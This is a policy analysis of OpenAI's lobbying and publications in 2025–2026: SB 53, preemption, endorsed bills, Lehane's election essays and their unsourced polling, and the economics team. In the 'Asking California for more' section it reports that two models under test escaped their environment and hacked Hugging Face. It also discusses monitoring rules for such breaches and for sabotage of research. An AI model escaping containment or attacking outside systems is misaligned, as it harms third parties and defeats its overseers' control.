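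OpenAI described itself in both places as a nonprofit "dedicated to building AI that benefits all of humanity". A nonprofit board oversaw the organization, but a for-profit subsidiary built and sold the models, and OpenAI was trying to turn that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's stated mission is to *ensure* that AGI benefits humanity, which is broader than building it and could include supporting regulation.

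### What California agreed to

The law that Newsom signed on 29 September contains a much narrower deemed-compliance route, which applies only to incident reporting. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with standards equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. California treats the developer as compliant only to the extent that it meets that standard, and failing to meet it violates state law. Neither the EU Code nor a testing agreement with CAISI would qualify for this route.

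Lehane sent OpenAI's request seven weeks before the signing, when lawmakers could still change the bill, although The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* placed it after the signing. Lawmakers then cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and counted some kinds of safety incident only if they caused harm, according to a September analysis for the California State Assembly. They also dropped the audits, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described the result as based more on "trust" than "verify". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the tech industry had lobbied for a weaker law. There is no public evidence of which changes, if any, OpenAI brought about.

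After the signing, Lehane wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to matching federal standards. Kwon went further, writing "We did not oppose SB53" and describing OpenAI's input as comments on harmonization. The blogger thezvi collected these statements and the angry replies in *OpenAI #15*. Kwon had a point formally, since the Assembly's September analysis doesn't list OpenAI among the bill's opponents, but Lehane's proposal would have exempted OpenAI from almost everything in the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 53 at the advocacy group Encode and received a subpoena from OpenAI, called the letter an attempt to gut the bill.

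Former insiders were critical too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former employee, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew what was going on. Both were responding to Calvin's whole account, including the subpoenas, rather than to the letter alone.

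### Endorsements and a federal blueprint

OpenAI first used The Prompt to endorse legislation in May 2026, when *Intelligence as a Utility* backed two bills: the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill to protect young social media users, and Illinois SB 315, a frontier safety bill. OpenAI praised SB 315 for focusing on the most capable models and for closely following the frameworks in California and New York, which brought a national standard nearer. SB 315 also required independent audits, which California had dropped the year before.

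A month earlier, OpenAI had backed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that the protection would cover companies that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the approach was very weak and the bill was unlikely to pass. By June, OpenAI was writing that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors from responsibility". SB 3444's protection was conditional, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI's emphasis had changed a great deal in two months.

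That sentence comes from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal law. OpenAI wanted Congress to build on the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers would have to assess severe risks, publish safety plans, hire independent auditors every year, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The CAISI evaluations in OpenAI's June agenda would start once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release. As in the agenda, federal law would preempt state laws only once the framework was "in place", and only where those laws addressed "the same frontier safety risks". States would keep authority over areas such as youth protection and electricity.

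In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security + Technology markup of OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) worried most about timing. Congress can preempt state laws in a day, but the evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors that OpenAI's plan relies on don't exist yet. If "in place" only means that Congress has passed a law, state rules could disappear years before the federal system works. Khan also noted that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", which several of the duties depend on, and that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures.

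Congress could reduce this danger by immediately copying SB 53's disclosure duties into federal law. Khan considers transparency the part of the blueprint that is most ready to implement. The testing would still come later, and until then states could not try their own approaches.

Other reactions were more favorable. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi found the blueprint better than expected and a serious starting point for a deal, but feared federal officials might not enforce the law and Congress might never return to the subject after preempting the states. Calvin was similarly wary of preemption. Dean Ball, who had joined OpenAI by August, thought testing by a civilian agency, mostly without classified information, was a good way to avoid a licensing system.

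*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on 15 July, describes what OpenAI calls reverse federalism. States pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. Lehane listed published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the three core elements. He warned that going further risked "policy creep", and that states would be engaging in "mission creep" if they took on national security reviews. Kwon made a similar point about national security in 2024.

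Calvin later wrote that reverse federalism "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". States have often tried out laws before Congress took them up, but OpenAI also wants a ceiling, with states matching one another's laws and going no further.

### Asking California for more

That advice changed about five weeks later. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it anyway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, a limit that seems to date from the late amendments of 2025.

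On 21 August, Global Affairs asked on LinkedIn for SB 53 to cover models in training, a request that also ran in The Prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180". Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor for model behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development. These requests added to its June proposal, which called for incident reports only for deployed models. However, the monitoring duty as worded would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research.

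In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specializes in AI control systems, said extra monitoring would be expensive and could become a "moat" for OpenAI against newer companies if California eventually applied the rules to them. He added that the safeguards might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself had warned in August 2025 that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". However, most of SB 53's heavier duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so this advantage depends on California lowering that threshold.

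A week later, in OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company wrote to Newsom again, this time to support a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, formally endorsed that bill and three others:

- SB 813, to designate independent organizations that can assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, to set standards for AI auditors;
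- AB 1864, to make gene-synthesis companies screen for dangerous orders.

All four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only Newsom's signature. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before, and said the recent jump in capabilities had made it reconsider. He was less frank about SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI "has supported" it, but The Next Web found no support from the company until after Newsom had signed it.

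### A new aim or a new method?

OpenAI's position on preemption is the best evidence that it changed only its method. Kwon in 2024 and Lehane in 2026 both wanted the federal government to handle frontier safety. Fighting the states had also stopped working. California passed SB 53, and in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to block state AI laws. If states copy one another's laws, Congress can adopt the same text, and a company that helped shape it can hope to keep out anything it dislikes. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, pointed out in August that some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

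But the rules OpenAI wants from Washington have changed too. In March 2025 it offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state laws. By September 2026 Lehane was calling for mandatory national requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also wrote that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place", which is hard to reconcile with his July warning about policy creep. He still preferred a federal system but endorsed SB 813, which gives California a role in highly technical safety assessments, a field he had recently wanted to leave to federal experts.

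OpenAI has therefore changed its view of how strictly frontier models should be regulated, but not of who should ultimately regulate them. How much this change matters will depend on the bill Congress writes. A federal law could preempt state laws while requiring less than they do, and OpenAI has not said it would oppose such a law. Lehane said only that the company expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He didn't say whether he meant above the largely voluntary federal system or above the state laws that Congress would override.

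## Are the publications research or campaign material?

OpenAI publishes both, and sometimes opens them with the same greeting. Some issues of The Prompt report research whose methods outsiders can examine. Lehane wrote his two election essays to influence campaigns, and he supports them largely with figures that readers cannot check.

### Advice for the midterms

In January 2026 The Prompt still opened by promising to share what OpenAI learns in its work. Below that promise, in *How to Win as an AI Populist*, Lehane printed a stump speech. Candidates had been asking him what to say about AI, he explained, and he was answering in a personal capacity. A candidate giving the speech would tell working people that too few of them benefit from AI, reject two "loud extremes" and promise a "third path". Lehane added six proposals:

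- guarantee every American a basic level of access to AI before 2030, and treat AI literacy as being as fundamental as reading;
- set a national goal that links AI use to a middle-class income of $147,000, press AI companies to share live data on productivity gains, and loosen occupational licensing;
- create a type of company in which the public owns about a third;
- require age checks and time limits for children, and keep companion bots away from them;
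- invest heavily in energy and data centers;
- change the law so that every family can use AI for health.

OpenAI would gain from most of these proposals. Guaranteed access would bring it customers, for example, and data centers would bring it computing power. The ownership proposal could cost its investors money, but Lehane used OpenAI as the model because it had allocated about 30% of its business to a foundation that also governs the company. However, the public doesn't own the foundation's shares and can't vote out its directors.

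Lehane gave no sources for his numbers. He wrote that families in places with little healthcare "already rely on AI for better outcomes", and cited more than 500,000 health-related messages a week from those areas. Only OpenAI can verify that count, and even if it is accurate, it measures how often people ask ChatGPT about their health, not whether their health improves. He also wrote that "not even Sen. Bernie Sanders" could oppose data centers that cut costs and created union jobs. According to Lawfare, Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are sponsors of a bill to pause construction of new data centers nationwide.

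### A memo for 2028

Politicians received Lehane's second essay, "2028: The AI Election", before subscribers to The Prompt did. Sina's *OpenAI喊话2028美大选候选人* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, reported that he had sent it privately to about six possible presidential candidates, several members of Congress and other prominent politicians. Politico published the full text two days before The Prompt did.

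It was also part of a larger plan, which *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described as a "policy and PR blitz" for the weeks after the midterms. The blitz was to use proposals that Lehane's team had been collecting since August, "some new and some repackaged", and was aimed partly at presidential hopefuls. Lehane told the reporters that one could chase the moment or "seek to inform the moment via the power of ideas".

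Lehane asks candidates five questions about how they would keep people in control of AI, change taxes, deal with children and jobs, make life more affordable and stay ahead of China. He also suggests answers. *OpenAI вже намагається вплинути на вибори 2028 року в США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, lists mandatory safety standards, independent assessments and automatic shutdowns among them. On taxes, Lehane proposes incentives for workers to learn AI skills, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new approaches to employee ownership and profit sharing. None of this would guarantee workers a share of AI's profits or make companies pay for the layoffs they cause.

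Lehane compares the moment to 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered the New Deal. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which advocates AI regulation, objected that the New Deal used state power to benefit the public, while OpenAI is a private company promoting policies for its own benefit. Brennan suggested looking instead at corporate tax rates, tax breaks for hiring people rather than automating their jobs, and limits on market power. An OpenAI industrial policy paper had drawn a similar reaction earlier in 2026. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* called that paper "expressly engineered" to appeal to the party likely to win the midterms.

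In the essay's most dramatic argument, as Stanciuc recounts it, Lehane imagines an early Democratic event at which the candidates have to raise their hands if they support a moratorium on data centers. In his scenario, the US loses its lead to China six months later for lack of computing power. The raised hands could then become "the 2028 version of the 2002 vote to go to war in Iraq", presumably meaning a popular position that politicians later regretted.

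This is a reasonable warning about embarrassment but a weak argument about policy. A candidate's raised hand doesn't stop construction, and even a real moratorium on new sites would leave existing data centers running. Lehane addressed the warning to Democrats, but Republicans have also supported moratoriums. The Bulwark's *Politicians Suddenly Notice Everybody Hates Data Centers* reported that the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, signed one in August pending an audit of data centers' energy use.

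Lehane has better support for his claim that data centers became a proxy for wider worries. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) had made much the same point in July. But he wrote that this happened "naturally and by design" without saying whose design it was. According to Stanciuc, the memo also cites OpenAI's discovery of likely Chinese Communist Party influence operations. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is more cautious and describes accounts "likely originating from China".

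### Whose polls?

The 2028 essay contains several polling figures, and Lehane says little about where they come from.

| Figure | Source given in the essay |
|---|---|
| 65% of voters said AI would be important to their choices in 2026 | "polling I've seen" |
| Voters prefer someone who leads their party on AI policy to someone who follows it, by 25 points | "polling I've done" |
| 66% support continued AI development, including 53% who want stronger safeguards; 24% favor a pause | None stated, but it directly follows his own polling |
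| Half of Americans use an AI tool at least a few times a week | None |
| 81% of voters say AI couldn't have a soul; 15% say it could | None |

He doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, date or question wording for any of the polls, so readers can't tell who paid for them or what answers respondents could choose from.

This matters most for the 66% who support development. If 53% want development with stronger safeguards, only 13% support it without asking for them. Lehane could also have summarized the poll as showing that 77% want stronger safeguards or a pause. He published the numbers needed to calculate this, but he led with the figure that suits a company developing AI.

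Independent polls from 2026 are less favorable to AI. In April, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'* (Angelo, 2026) cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. This doesn't contradict Lehane, since people can dislike AI and still prefer regulated development to a pause, but it does mean that his 66% shouldn't be read as goodwill toward the industry.

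A Harvard/MIT poll was more favorable to OpenAI. It found that 40% of Americans supported data centers in their area and 32% opposed them, Axios reported in June. Neither of these polls included a question about pausing AI development, so they can't be used to check Lehane's 24% figure.

His 65% figure probably overstates how much AI mattered in the midterms. Many people will call a subject important when a pollster asks about it directly, even if it doesn't decide their vote. According to the TechCrunch report, AI wasn't a dominant issue in the election, although opposition to data centers was a major issue in several races.

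Lehane also draws doubtful conclusions from the last two figures. He notes that regular users of AI tend to trust it more, and expects voters in 2028 to be more familiar with it. But people may use AI more because they already trust it, so wider use at work or school might not persuade those who don't. He cites the poll about souls as proof that the public "knows where it stands" on whether people should stay in charge. But someone could believe that AI has no soul and still want it to approve loans or read X-rays without a human.

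### "Accelerationists" and "doomer elites"

In both essays Lehane makes his position look moderate by placing it between two extremes. The January essay describes "accelerationists" who trusted the market to sort everything out, and "doomer elites" who predicted that AI would wipe out 20% of jobs and wanted a small group of establishment decision-makers to control it. He asked "Guess who?" but didn't name or quote anyone.

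Readers who follow the industry would probably have guessed that the target was Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Lehane's November essay mentions a very similar prediction "by some". In June 2025 OpenAI had also said that some in the industry allegedly raise money by scaring people. As with Zhipu, readers had to infer that the target might be a competitor.

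Lehane was blunter in interviews. In April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, he told the San Francisco Standard that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. He said doomers had a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He also mocked the opposite extreme, in which everyone lives by the beach and paints in watercolors. Angelo found some support for his doubts about extreme predictions in a survey of 6,000 executives published that February, in which the vast majority had seen little effect from AI on their operations.

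Gizmodo replied that AI executives had issued such warnings themselves, partly as a sales tactic, and were now telling everyone else to calm down. OpenAI's history supports this criticism. In May 2023 Altman proposed to the Senate that companies developing large language models should need a license, a position he later walked back. In his January speech, Lehane attacked people who want to leave AI to "elites, experts, and regulators". That phrase is unfriendly, but it could describe a licensing system like the one Altman proposed.

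The extremes on either side of Lehane's third path have also changed. In January, one extreme was people who wanted to "slow or stop AI". By November, OpenAI had slowed some of its own training, Lehane was promoting mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful systems, and people who opposed speed limits had become one of the extremes. Throughout, his third path has matched OpenAI's position at the time.

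Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, gave a less flattering explanation for this kind of change. She said public fear of AI had made it untenable for technology companies to oppose every rule, so the next best move was "to place yourself in the driver's seat".

Nathan Calvin of Encode accused OpenAI of being inconsistent about liability. The January essay promised that "when AI companies win, Americans win, too", but none of its six proposals covers who pays when AI causes harm. In April OpenAI backed the Illinois bill that would have limited lawsuits over catastrophes. It dropped its support after employees expressed disappointment, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

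### The economists

The dispute over OpenAI's economic research is more serious, because readers have more reason to trust an economist's findings than a campaign speech. In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two researchers had left the company, including Tom Cunningham of the economic research team. In his farewell message, Cunningham reportedly wrote that the team was being stifled and was becoming an advocacy arm for OpenAI. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky's profile of Lehane for Transformer, repeated WIRED's account, but Cunningham declined to comment for the profile.

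OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, wouldn't discuss individual departures. She defended the team's "rigorous analysis" and credited Lehane with pushing to hire Ronnie Chatterji, a former Commerce Department chief economist, as OpenAI's chief economist. She said that because OpenAI builds these systems, pointing out problems isn't enough, and the company should be "both first to truth and come with solutions".

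Chatterji's experience is a fair argument for the quality of the work. It is weaker evidence of the team's independence, since the head of policy helped recruit him and he has written for the policy team's newsletter. A company can do careful research and still avoid publishing results that hurt it. WIRED's account doesn't prove that this happened to any particular study, but Cunningham worked on the team and was in a position to know.

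The best counterexample is the study of ChatGPT use that OpenAI's economists released in September 2025 with the Harvard economist David Deming. Cunningham co-wrote it. The researchers used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages by topic and purpose, so that nobody had to read users' conversations. They published the instructions they gave the classifiers and compared the results with human judgments on a public set of chats. Outsiders can repeat that comparison, but they can't repeat the analysis of the private messages.

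By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from about half in mid-2024. That finding was also inconvenient for a company selling productivity tools.

Most of OpenAI's other findings are harder to check. The 2024 infrastructure paper at least stated the assumptions behind its job estimates, so readers can dispute the estimates. The Zhipu issue relied mostly on OpenAI's own analysts, and the threat reports depend on account records that only OpenAI holds. Lehane's essays have the least support, yet they went out in the same newsletter.

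### Lehane's political operation

Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including former OpenAI employees, former colleagues of Lehane and lawmakers. She portrays his essays as one part of a political operation, and writes that he talks about AI "like a politician running for office", except that he is promoting a technology. He had earlier fought housing rules for Airbnb and helped set up Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. (A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't coordinate its spending with candidates.)

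His account of his methods helps explain his prose. In a talk at Amherst College, he said that people facing attacks should make public who is behind them, what their motives are and how they stand to benefit, so that the attackers face consequences. "Guess who?" is a partial example of this approach.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, launched in August 2025 with funding from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Lehane advised on its creation. The super PAC ran attack ads against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier safety law. In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (September 2026) contrasted this spending with Lehane's call for reverse federalism, since OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign to override the states.

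OpenAI employees pressed Lehane about Leading the Future at a tense meeting in May 2026, according to Transformer. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post saying that it did not direct the group's activities and that no outside political group spoke for it. A month earlier, the head of an affiliated organization had told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI, and OpenAI said Lehane had been consulted at the start but was not currently involved. OpenAI says Brockman's donations were personal.

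The profile has weaker evidence connecting Lehane to OpenAI's conduct in lawsuits. OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that opposed its restructuring, including Encode, and demanded Calvin's communications with Elon Musk, including any about SB 53. After the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, OpenAI's lawyers asked for videos and guest lists from his memorial service. Lapowsky found people who saw Lehane's style in these tactics but no evidence that he was involved, and the Raine family's lawyer said he had none either. OpenAI said its legal team handled the document requests, and Jason Kwon called the subpoenas "a routine step in litigation". The company also says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane took over policy.

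Transformer may also be biased here. Lapowsky discloses that the Future of Life Institute has funded both Encode and the center that publishes Transformer.

Lehane's admirers agree that he fights hard. Emilie Choi of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company whose board includes Lehane, used the phrase "guerilla warrior" as praise. Jim Steyer, who runs the child safety group Common Sense Media, said Lehane "always has a job to do" but "truly cares about kids and families". Steyer's group had called OpenAI's rival ballot measure on child safety a "cynical attempt to protect the status quo" before the two sides agreed on a joint measure. Asked whether he stood by that criticism, Steyer said, "We said what we said."
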